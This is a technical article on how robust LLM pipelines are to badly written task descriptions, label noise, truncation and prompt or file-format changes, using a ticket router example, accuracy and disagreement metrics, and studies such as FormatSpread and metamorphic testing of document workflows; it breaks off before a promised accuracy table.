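# Robustness of LLM pipelines to badly written task descriptions, wrong labels and small context windows

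## What an LLM pipeline reads and how its robustness is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces words likely to follow it. An LLM pipeline is software built around one or more calls to such a model. It collects inputs from several sources, joins them into a single text (the prompt), sends the prompt to the model, and turns the reply into a decision, a text or an action.

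In practice, those inputs usually have faults. The instructions may be hastily written, some old records may be filed under the wrong heading, and a customer may paste in more text than the model can take. Robustness is the degree to which the pipeline keeps working despite such faults. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to maintain consistent performance, reliability and intended behaviour when inputs, contexts or the underlying data vary. Their definition covers deliberate attacks as well as accidental faults like these.

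### A ticket router

Picture an insurance company with ten support teams. A ticket about a forgotten password should reach account management, and a complaint about a refused claim should reach claims disputes. Doyle (2024), in *Classification with Claude*, builds a small classifier for this kind of job as a tutorial for Anthropic's Claude models. Read its ten categories as ten teams and it becomes a ticket router. For each new ticket the code assembles a prompt from these parts:

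- an instruction to sort the ticket into one of the listed categories
- the list of categories, each with a few lines on what belongs there
- up to five past tickets, each with its category, or label
- the new ticket

The model replies with a category name between two tags, and ordinary code extracts the name so that the ticket can go to the right team. This code is stricter than a human reader would be. For example, the code in Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide to a similar task, returns an empty label when the expected tags are missing, even if the reply names the right category.

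The instruction and the category list make up the task description, the part of the input that tells the model what to do. The past tickets make this a few-shot prompt, one that includes a few solved examples. These tickets come from an example pool, which in Doyle's case holds 68 labeled tickets. The code converts each stored ticket into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the new ticket and picks the five closest matches, leaving out any below a set similarity.

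Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, write the assembly of a few-shot prompt as a formula. Take an instruction $inst$, solved examples $D_1, \dots, D_n$, a new item $D_{n+1}$, a format $p$ and some spacing $c$. The prompt is then

$$inst \; c \; p(D_1) \; c \; p(D_2) \; c \cdots c \; p(D_n) \; c \; p(D_{n+1}),$$

with the answer slot of the last item left empty for the model to fill. The format $p$ is only a template. One version might read "Ticket: … Team: …" and another "TICKET - … TEAM - …".

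A model reads text in tokens, units of about four characters of English, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call. Many models work well only up to some shorter length, called the effective context window. Suppose the task description takes 600 tokens, the five past tickets 750 and a typical new ticket 150, for a total of 1,500. If a customer then pastes in a year of correspondence, 40,000 characters long, the prompt grows by about 10,000 tokens and no longer fits in a window of 8,000.

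### Three ordinary faults

Research on the robustness of earlier machine learning systems dealt mainly with noise in the data. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* that with LLMs, the quality of the task description and examples and the length of the prompt matter too. Any of these can go wrong by accident in the ticket router.

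The task description may be badly written, either because the text is messy or because it lacks something the model needs.

The example pool may contain label noise, which is the share of stored examples with wrong labels. If 7 of the 68 past tickets carry the wrong category, label noise is about 10%. Experimenters usually add such errors on purpose and choose which kind to add. In uniform noise, each wrong label is drawn at random from all the other classes, so a password ticket might be labeled Policy Comparisons. In confusable noise, the wrong label comes from the classes most similar to the true one. For example, one ticket in Doyle's pool is from a customer asking why their car insurance renewal costs more than usual. Its label is Billing Inquiries, but a clerk could easily have chosen Billing Disputes, which covers complaints about unexpected charges, and a colleague checking the pool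 might well miss the error.

When the input is too long for the context window, a common solution is truncation, where the software drops part of the input so that the rest fits. The damage depends on which part is dropped. The model may lose the customer's latest message if the software cuts the end of the prompt, or the instruction for handling a long ticket if it cuts the beginning.

### Bad form and bad content

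In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed research papers and vendors' guidelines and sorted the ways prompts fail into six groups: specification and intent; input and content; structure and formatting; context and memory; performance and efficiency; and maintainability and engineering. Truncation has its own entry under context and memory. A wrong label fits the entry for misleading or incorrect information, under input and content.

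Defects in a task description fall into several of these groups, but for measurement it is more useful to divide them simply into defects of form and defects of content. A defect is one of form if a careful person could still work out the intended task from the damaged text, and one of content if that person would have to guess or ask. The defects in this table come from the taxonomy, and the examples apply them to the ticket router.

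| Kind | Defect | In the ticket router |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Typos, broken markup | "Catagory" in the instruction; a tag opens the category list and nothing closes it |
| Form | Poor order | The rule about the output stands between two past tickets |
| Content | Ambiguous instruction | "Send it to the best team", with no hint of what "best" means |
| Content | Underspecified constraints | No rule for a ticket that raises two problems |
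| Content | Conflicting instructions | One line allows a single team, another asks for every team that applies |
| Content | Missing context | The list includes "Tier 2" without explaining what that team does |

The two divisions do not always match. Tian and colleagues place an undefined output format under structure and formatting, but a prompt with no rule for how to answer is missing information, which a tidier layout would not supply.

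Bad form doesn't change the right team for each ticket, so a change in the pipeline's decisions shows a lack of robustness. When the content is bad, the right team may no longer follow from the input, and a lower score doesn't separate the effect of the missing information from the model's ability to fill the gap. A better model might cope with any amount of untidiness, but it cannot know a company rule that nobody wrote down, though it may guess well or ask.

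Tian and colleagues also tie every defect to the particular model, context budget, decoding settings and standard of acceptance under which it causes a failure. An unclosed tag that causes one model to fail may not affect another, so reading the prompt alone doesn't show how much harm a defect does.

### Measures

Take $N$ tickets whose correct teams $y_i$ are known, and write $D_i^v$ for the team the router picks for ticket $i$ when it receives version $v$ of the input. Version 0 is the input without the fault. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions,

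$$A_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[D_i^v = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. $A_0$ is the clean baseline, the same system's score on the same items without the fault. The damage is then

$$\text{drop} = A_0 - A_v, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{A_0 - A_v}{A_0}.$$

The drop in accuracy is in percentage points. A router that falls from 90% to 72% loses 18 points, a relative drop of 20%. One that falls from 40% to 22% also loses 18 points, but its relative drop is 45%. Neither measure accounts for correct answers that come from guessing. If a router chooses between two teams that get equal shares of the work, random guessing scores 50%. A fall from 90% to 50% therefore leaves the router no better than guessing, although the relative drop is only 44%.

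Sometimes there are several versions and none of them is the faulty one, as with prompt formats that mean the same. For this situation Sclar and colleagues use the format spread, the gap between the best and the worst score:

$$\text{format spread} = \max_v A_v - \min_v A_v.$$

Trying more formats can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread measured over ten formats is a lower bound on the spread over all plausible formats.

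All these measures compare totals. The disagreement rate compares single decisions:

$$d(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[D_i^u \neq D_i^v].$$

Measuring consistency requires no correct answers, only two inputs that mean the same, which is the idea behind metamorphic testing in software engineering. With more than two versions, disagreement can be counted in different ways. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, count an item as a disagreement if any two versions lead to different decisions. The consistency rate that Kumar and Mishra describe averages over all pairs of versions. If three of four formats send a ticket to Billing Inquiries and one sends it to Billing Disputes, the any-two rule counts a full disagreement, while the pairwise rule counts half a disagreement because three of the six pairs differ.

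"Worst case over variants" can also mean two things. One is simply the lowest score, $\min_v A_v$. The other, which Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, call reliable capability, is the share of items that the system gets right under every version:

$$A_{\text{strict}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_v \mathbf{1}[D_i^v = y_i].$$

It can never be higher than the lowest single score, and it may be a good deal lower.

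Suppose the router handles the same 100 tickets in two formats and gets 90 right in each. The drop from one format to the other is zero, and so is the format spread. But if the errors are on tickets 1 to 10 in the first format and 11 to 20 in the second, exactly one format gives the right team for each of those 20 tickets. The disagreement rate is therefore 20%, and only 80 tickets are right under both formats. The two accuracy figures don't show that the choice of format determines whether 20 customers' messages reach the right team.

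Had both formats led to the same wrong team on the same ten tickets, accuracy would still be 90% twice over and disagreement would be zero. Accuracy does set limits. Two versions can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, and they must disagree at least as often as their scores differ:

$$|A_u - A_v| \;\le\; d(u,v) \;\le\; (1-A_u) + (1-A_v).$$

For two scores of 90% that leaves everything from 0% to 20% open.

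Low disagreement does not prove quality either. A router that sends every ticket to General Inquiries is perfectly consistent but misroutes every ticket that belongs elsewhere. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) documents a less obvious case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Anthropic accordingly lists consistency and routing accuracy as separate targets for a ticket router.

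### The same tickets, and the same run twice

A disagreement rate makes sense only if both versions handle the same tickets. Accuracy comparisons also need the same tickets, though less obviously. If the clean prompt is tested on Monday's tickets and the messy one on Tuesday's, the messy prompt may score lower only because Tuesday's tickets were harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two students who sat exams in different years, where the better mark may only reflect an easier exam.

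Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the statistics. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the scores on a single item, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, under two conditions. When both conditions use the same $N$ items, the variance of the difference in accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{N}.$$

When the same items tend to be hard under both conditions, the covariance is positive and reduces the noise. It is zero when the conditions are tested on separate sets of items. Suppose the clean router gets 90 of 100 tickets right and the faulty one gets 84, all of which the clean router also gets right. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 6-point drop has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so it could easily be chance. If they are paired by ticket, the standard error is about 2.4 points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 11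 points. Pairing doesn't reduce the noise this way when the errors fall on different tickets, as in the earlier 90-of-100 case, but only pairing reveals the 20 disagreements there.

Pairing does not remove the model's own randomness. The temperature setting controls how freely a model picks among likely next tokens, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. This does not guarantee identical outputs, although Doyle sets temperature to zero and presents this as a way to ensure consistent predictions for the same input. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *GYROval* (2026), states that at temperature zero "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls". *GYROval* attributes this to how the provider's processors batch requests. In repeated trials in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), verdicts changed less often at temperature zero, but they still changed. The self-audit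 in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that even a study's conclusion can change depending only on which repeat run is used.

So the router must first be run twice on the same tickets with the same prompt. The share of tickets on which the two runs differ is $r$. If results differ between two formats on 8% of tickets, the format explains very little of that difference when $r$ is 7%, but most of it when $r$ is 1%. The number of runs must match as well. Under the any-two rule, a ticket has more chances to change teams over four formats than over two repeats, so four formats run once each should be compared with one format run four times.

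Repeated runs also make the accuracy figures less noisy. Miller shows that averaging $K$ runs per ticket divides the variance from randomness between runs by $K$. Only adding more tickets reduces the variance from which tickets were chosen for the test. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study. A ticket that goes to Billing Inquiries in 60% of runs at the normal temperature will go there in nearly every run at zero, so the results will no longer show that the decision was close.

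## The same question in different prompt formats

Changing a template from "Ticket:" to "TICKET -" alters a prompt's format but not its meaning, and a clerk would send the customer's message to the same team either way. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that the language models of the time often gave different answers after changes this small. Those models are now several generations old, but later studies still cite the largest figure from the experiment.

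### FormatSpread

Sclar and colleagues called their tool FormatSpread. It needs an exact rule for which formats mean the same, so they wrote a grammar, a small set of rules that builds every permitted format from parts. The basic part is a field:

$$B_1(d, s, f) := f(d)\; s\; \texttt{<text>}$$

Here $d$ is a descriptor such as "Ticket", $f$ sets its casing, $s$ is a separator such as a colon or a dash, and the last slot holds the text of the ticket. Another rule joins several fields with a spacing $c$, such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars. A separate rule for lists of answer options sets whether the labels are letters or Roman numerals and whether they are wrapped as, for example, (A) or [A].

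Two formats are equivalent if the same rules produce them from the same descriptors. "Ticket:" may therefore become "TICKET -" but not "Message:", since a synonym could shift the meaning. Other restrictions keep the formats natural. For instance, if two separators match in the original format, they must change together.

Even five separators, four casings and six spacings give 120 formats, and testing each on 1,000 items would take 120,000 model calls. FormatSpread works within a fixed budget by treating the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and each test item is a play that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The search then runs as follows:

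1. For each format $i$, count the items tested so far, $N_i$, and the right answers among them, $S_i$.
2. Draw a plausible accuracy at random, $\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\ \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ express a guess from before the first test.
3. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of fresh items and update its counts.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone.
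5. Spend the other half in the same way on the format with the lowest draw, keeping all the earlier counts.

This method is called Thompson sampling. A format that has been tested only a few times has a wide range of plausible accuracies, so the method still tests it occasionally, but it soon stops using the budget on clearly mediocre formats. The results of the two searches together give the format spread.

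Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten random formats per task and keeping the solved examples and their order the same. The median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every setting of the LLaMA-2 models, and the largest spread, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. On GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The medians are a better guide than the maximums to what a typical task loses.

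The choice of format also affected comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least 2 points in another format. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a team that switches models can't assume that its old template will still work well.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give an example in which only the casing of one heading changes:

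| | First format | Second format |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs? | the same |
| Heading of the options | Answers: | ANSWERS: |
| Options | A. chickens, B. dogs, C. frogs, D. turtles | the same |
| Model's choice | B (right) | A (wrong) |

### Is the scoring to blame?

A score depends on both the model's answer and how it is checked. Sclar and colleagues mainly took the valid answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. When they instead checked whether the written reply began with the expected answer, the spreads were even larger.

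In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from checks like these. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts into 12 templates that differ in how they word the instruction, label the options and request the reply. The researchers scored the replies once with each benchmark's usual rule and once with an LLM judge, which was given the question and the correct answer and decided whether the reply meant the same as that answer.

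On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual rule. The standard deviation was 28 points under that rule and 0.5 points under the judge. Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. A separate comparison of two judges in the same paper also gives a standard deviation near 0.5 points.

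They also ranked the models under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order every time:

| Benchmark | Usual rule | Agreement under the rule | Agreement under the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (four open models) | Probabilities of the options | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions (four open models) | Probabilities of the options | 0.15 | 0.50 |
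| NarrativeQA, questions about stories | Word overlap with the reference answer | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | Extraction and algebraic comparison | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper's text gives 0.40 for NarrativeQA and its results table gives 0.59, but the rise to 0.87 is large either way. The MATH row shows that a rule can do as well as a judge if it recognises equivalent answers, which exact matching does not. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) tested the official exact-match score for the DROP benchmark, which gave correct answers 100% in their original form but only 33.3% in equivalent forms.

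Human annotators then checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as support for their view. On the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and on GPQA Diamond that share was 48%. Twelve templates give each question many chances to change, but random variation between runs is an unlikely cause because the models always chose the most probable next token. The paper makes a good case against large swings in average accuracy, but its human check suggests that many individual answers can still change, as they did with the two router formats that both scored 90%.

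A correct answer that the code can't read is a measurement error in a benchmark but a failure in a pipeline, where the code that reads the answer is part of the system. For example, if the model's reply to a ticket lacks the expected tags, the ticket isn't processed any further.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four open models on questions from seven benchmarks, with answers in five formats, including a plain answer, lines with named fields, and strict JSON. When asked for JSON with no extra markup, Phi-4 still opened 85% of its replies with a code-block marker. The scoring code could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Phi-4's average format spread over the seven benchmarks was 76 points, compared with 55 for Gemma-2-9B, 22 for Mistral-7B and 2 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

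These formats require different kinds of output, so they are not equivalent in FormatSpread's sense. Mehta also capped replies at 24 tokens, which may have cut some answers off. But the share of readable replies explained most of the differences in accuracy. With model, task and format held constant, each extra point in that share went with about 0.8 points more accuracy.

### Which models are sensitive

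Accuracy also hides some changes in behaviour. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question gets the same score as one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that captures the difference. Take $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with the same intent, and let $y_j$ be the model's reply to $x_j$, with a length of $L_j$ tokens. The sensitivity on this set is

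$$\psi = \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\left|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j},$$

where the mean runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts. The POSIX index is the average of $\psi$ over all sets in a dataset. Each term asks how much the probability of a reply changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. The index needs no correct answers, and it is zero only if no such swap changes any probability.

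On multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-2-7B had an index of 1.12 for template changes, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling errors. With natural logarithms, 1.12 means that changing the template typically altered the probability of each token in the reply by a factor of about three. For open-ended requests, paraphrases had a larger effect than template changes or spelling errors in six of the eight models.

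Qin and colleagues analyzed 50 open models with a method that splits a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. In the question about eggs, changing the heading to "ANSWERS" barely affected the contribution of "lay" and "eggs" together, which went from 0.62 to 0.61. But it reduced the contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", the combination that makes dogs the right answer, from 0.52 to −0.06.

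They built a sensitivity measure from such changes and compared types of models. The results agree only partly with those of Chatterjee and colleagues:

| Factor | Chatterjee and colleagues, 8 models | Qin and colleagues, 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (further training on requests and good replies) | No reliable effect | Less sensitive than the base model in almost all pairs |
| More parameters | No reliable effect | Less sensitive within a series |
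| Mixture-of-experts design, where each token passes through only part of the network | Not compared | More sensitive than dense models, which use the whole network |
| One solved example in the prompt | Much less sensitive | Much less sensitive, with smaller gains from further examples |

Qin and colleagues' sample is larger and more recent, which is a reason to prefer their results on tuning and size. But their measure is less directly tied to the pipeline's output. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important word combinations changed substantially, so a model that scores lower on the measure may not change its answers proportionally less often. The measure can't exceed 2, and the models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, so format considerably affected even the least sensitive model. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models do worse because a different template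 can send the same question to different parts of the network.

The only remedy both studies agree on is to include solved examples in the prompt, which the ticket router already does by showing the model up to five past tickets. This helps but doesn't remove the effect of format, since the median spread of 7.5 points in FormatSpread came from prompts that also contained solved examples.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical explanation of why equivalent prompts get different answers at all. At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the states for two equivalent prompts, $\Delta h$ the difference between them, and $\pi(y)$ the probability of the correct next token. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in a function by its slope times the step:

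$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} \Delta h.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

$$\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert.$$

In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts, $\lVert \Delta h \rVert$, grows from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, and the upper bound grows with it. If the distance shrank towards zero instead, the two probabilities would have to be nearly equal. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison brings images of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

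Answers can stay the same even when the upper bound is high, and the approximation is only reliable for small steps. The better evidence is that the measured sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu set the difference to zero at a chosen layer. All their models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether the account applies to much larger ones.

### Current leading models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on leading models. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change a layout, to test whether a model that can do a task still does it when the wording or layout is different. They are not pure changes of format, because the correct answer may change too.

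Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question and used the runs to estimate the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly in four runs each, or 16 out of 16. This is a stricter version of reliable capability because it also requires a model to succeed in repeated runs.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right in all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
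| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Images explain a good part of these gaps, since 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The nine best models got all 16 right in 83% to 97% of the families that contain only text, which is what a ticket router reads. Rigid answer matching can't explain the gaps, because an LLM judge graded the answers and an audit found that only 3% of those marked wrong were possibly correct.

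The failures rarely seem to come from a missing skill. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had exactly one failed question, whereas a model that couldn't do the task should fail several. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of individual questions correctly in all four runs. If failures on the four near-identical questions in a family were independent, it would pass $0.938^4$ = 77.4% of families, and it actually passed 80.5%. Failing one question was therefore only weakly related to failing the others in its family.

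Sensitivity to surface changes explains only part of this shortfall. On average, about half of it came from randomness between runs, with a model getting the same question right in some runs and wrong in others. Some variants may also be harder, since in one family of variants 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The rates are also higher than in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of slightly older models had failed.

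In a pipeline, the reasoning effort setting may matter as much as the choice of model. Low effort is cheaper, which matters to a company that sorts thousands of tickets a day. But on mathematical and rule-following tasks, low effort cut Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of passing whole families from 97.5% to 55.1%. Gemini 4 Neon's overall rate was about the same at low effort as at the highest.

### Typos and edits in the instruction

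Liu and Chu compared the effects of small changes to open-ended requests. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors changed the hidden state most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by synonyms. They attribute this to tokenization, because a misspelled word splits into different tokens while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. However, Chatterjee and colleagues found that, in most models, paraphrases changed the probabilities of replies more than spelling errors did. Liu and Chu's paraphrases replaced only one to three words with synonyms, which may explain the difference.

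Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, measured how accuracy changes when only the instruction is altered. They tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks, using one program that changed characters and another that replaced words with near-synonyms. Character edits caused an average relative drop in accuracy of about 8%, and word replacements about 17%. Both programs searched for the most harmful edits, so ordinary careless typing would probably reduce accuracy less.

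Having a model correct the instruction before it is used worked best. Asking the same model to do this, with a few examples of corrections, cut the average drop by 42%. Repeating the correction up to five times raised this to 44%, and a model trained for the task reached 59%. In a pipeline this adds little computation, because the instruction is the same for every ticket and needs correcting only once.

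Correction helped much more with character edits than with word replacements. The plain version reduced the drop caused by character edits from 7.7% to 1.6%, but the drop caused by word replacements only from 17.4% to 13.0%. This fits the division between bad form and bad content. A reader can tell that "catagory" should be "category", but if a word is replaced with a correctly spelled one that has a slightly different meaning, the text may no longer show what the author intended.

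Instructions can improve accuracy even when they are unrelated to the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for such instructions and found some that matched or beat standard prompting methods on models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### Tolerant parsing, averaging and training

A team can't tell which remedy it needs from a test on one format. Mizrahi and colleagues made the general case for multi-prompt evaluation, which tests a model on many phrasings of each task. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that they evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrases changed both the scores and the ranking of the models. For the ticket router, it would be enough to test a handful of templates on the same labeled tickets and separately count the replies that the code could not read.

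If unreadable replies cause most of the loss, the easiest fix is a more tolerant parser that removes code markers before reading JSON, ignores case, and accepts a category name without its tags. The results for Gemma-2 suggest how much this could help, since the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5 once the scoring accepted the same answer in different words. But a parser can be too tolerant. If a reply says "this is not a Billing Dispute but a Billing Inquiry", code that takes the first category would send the ticket to the wrong team. It is safer to accept a reply only if it names exactly one category and to ask the model again otherwise.

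The software that runs a model can enforce an output format by blocking any token that would break it. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Ray found that this made all outputs valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points. The same paper cites Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who found that most closed models lost little or no accuracy with structured output. For the others, separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the loss.

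When a model chooses a different team under a different template, a tolerant parser does not help, but sending each ticket in several formats and taking the majority vote can. If each of three formats were wrong on 10% of tickets, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong on at most 2.8%. Real errors are not independent, because a ticket that is hard in one format tends to be hard in the others. In the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, a vote over several rewritten versions of the damaged instruction cut the drop in accuracy by 33%, less than correcting the instruction did. Voting also multiplies the number of model calls for every ticket.

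The obvious way to remove the sensitivity from the model itself is to train it on many phrasings of each task. In Sadrieh's comparison on four models, this gave the largest gains in average accuracy but did not reliably make the answers to individual items more consistent. One reason is that no phrasing is best for every item. On average, 54% of the variability on single items came from the interaction between the phrasing and the item, so dropping the worst phrasings would leave much of that variability.

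Sadrieh traces part of the problem to the way training combines the phrasings. Each phrasing produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would improve its answers. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total change. Sadrieh therefore adapts two methods for merging models. One drops the smallest changes, finds the prevailing direction for each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. The other drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, then selects and averages them in the same way. In models where training updated all the parameters, both methods nearly halved the variance on individual items with little loss of accuracy. They require access to the model's weights, so a company that uses a closed model through an API has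 to rely on correction, parsing and voting.

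## The same records uploaded in different file formats

FormatSpread varied the template of a text prompt, which a developer writes once and can test in advance. But many pipelines also accept files from users, which the provider's software converts before the model reads them. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether commercial document workflows reach the same decision when the same content is uploaded in a different file format.

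They chose workflows from OpenAI (running GPT-4o), Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen-Long). All four models are now well behind the leading ones. The formats were plain text (TXT), Markdown (text with simple marks for headings and lists), JSON (pairs of field names and values) and CSV (a table with commas between the cells). There were four tasks:

- MedQA: multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams
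- Construct: records with health and demographic fields, which the researchers assembled from public datasets
- DiscrimEval: decisions about people, from a set that Anthropic built to test for discrimination
- Credit Card: predicting whether a Taiwanese bank's client will default

Each workflow processed 250 items per task in all four formats, three times each, which makes 48,000 runs.

### What happens to an uploaded file

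Zhang and colleagues divide a document workflow into four stages:

1. Input: the software receives the file, identifies its type and extracts the content.
2. Organization: it turns the content into text or a small table for the model.
3. Reasoning: the model reads this version, picks out evidence and reaches a decision.
4. Output: the software passes the result to a person or another program.

The file format changes what the model sees during the first two stages. A text file keeps its sentences in order, while a CSV file becomes cells under column headings.

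Providers also process different file types differently. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, its API extracts the text from TXT, Markdown and JSON files, but takes at most the first 1,000 rows of a CSV file and adds a model-written summary. Anthropic's *Files API* lets developers send a CSV file either as plain text or to a tool that runs code. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini processes every document other than a PDF as normal text. These pages describe the current products, which may differ from the versions in the experiment.

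In one example, GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients should receive care first. When the record was a text file, the model noted a leg fracture, found nothing that made either patient more urgent, and gave them equal priority. When the same record was a CSV file, it cited the patients' jobs ("odd jobs" and "employee") and put Patient A first.

### Metamorphic testing

A software test normally compares a program's output with the right answer. For many tasks the right answer is unknown or impractical to find, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. One way around it is metamorphic testing, which *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces to a 1998 proposal by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes or stays the same as it should. For example, the sine of $x$ must equal the sine of $\pi - x$, so a program that returns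 two different values has a fault, even if the tester knows neither sine.

A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation, and once written, it can check any number of inputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) used 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests on three LLMs.

Zhang and colleagues defined three relations. Let $D(x,f)$ be the decision on record $x$ in format $f$, and $E(x,f)$ the kinds of evidence the workflow cites for it. Let $S(x,f)$ be 1 if all three runs give the same decision and 0 if they don't. For any two formats $f$ and $g$, a robust workflow should satisfy

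$$D(x,f) = D(x,g), \qquad \frac{|E(x,f) \cap E(x,g)|}{|E(x,f) \cup E(x,g)|} \ge 0.3, \qquad S(x,f) = S(x,g).$$

The first relation requires two answers to give the same decision, and its violation rate is the any-two disagreement rate. The second requires them to cite similar evidence. A program sorts the cited facts into categories such as age or symptom, and the fraction is the number of categories found in both answers divided by the number found in either. The threshold is lenient. For example, two answers pass if one cites symptoms and age and the other cites age and occupation, because they share one category out of three.

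The third relation requires a record's decision to be equally consistent across repeated runs in all four formats. A record fails if its decision stays the same between runs in one format but changes in another, so a record whose decision is erratic in all four still passes.

### Violations by workflow and format

On average, the decision differed between formats for 41.33% of items, the evidence for 25.14%, and the stability for 45.33%. The rates varied widely between workflows and tasks. In this table, the first number in each cell is the violation rate for decisions and the second is the rate for stability, both in percent:

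| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65.9 / 71.4 | 76.4 / 88.8 | 17.4 / 15.7 | 42.0 / 31.9 |
| Construct | 29.5 / 86.4 | 44.5 / 64.8 | 21.5 / 4.8 | 57.2 / 63.2 |
| DiscrimEval | 17.1 / 35.2 | 8.8 / 0.4 | 12.3 / 11.6 | 21.7 / 21.2 |
| Credit Card | 52.9 / 78.8 | 25.5 / 30.8 | 91.6 / 36.0 | 77.1 / 84.4 |

For MedQA and Construct, Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy. The next table shows how many points each workflow gained or lost compared with plain text:

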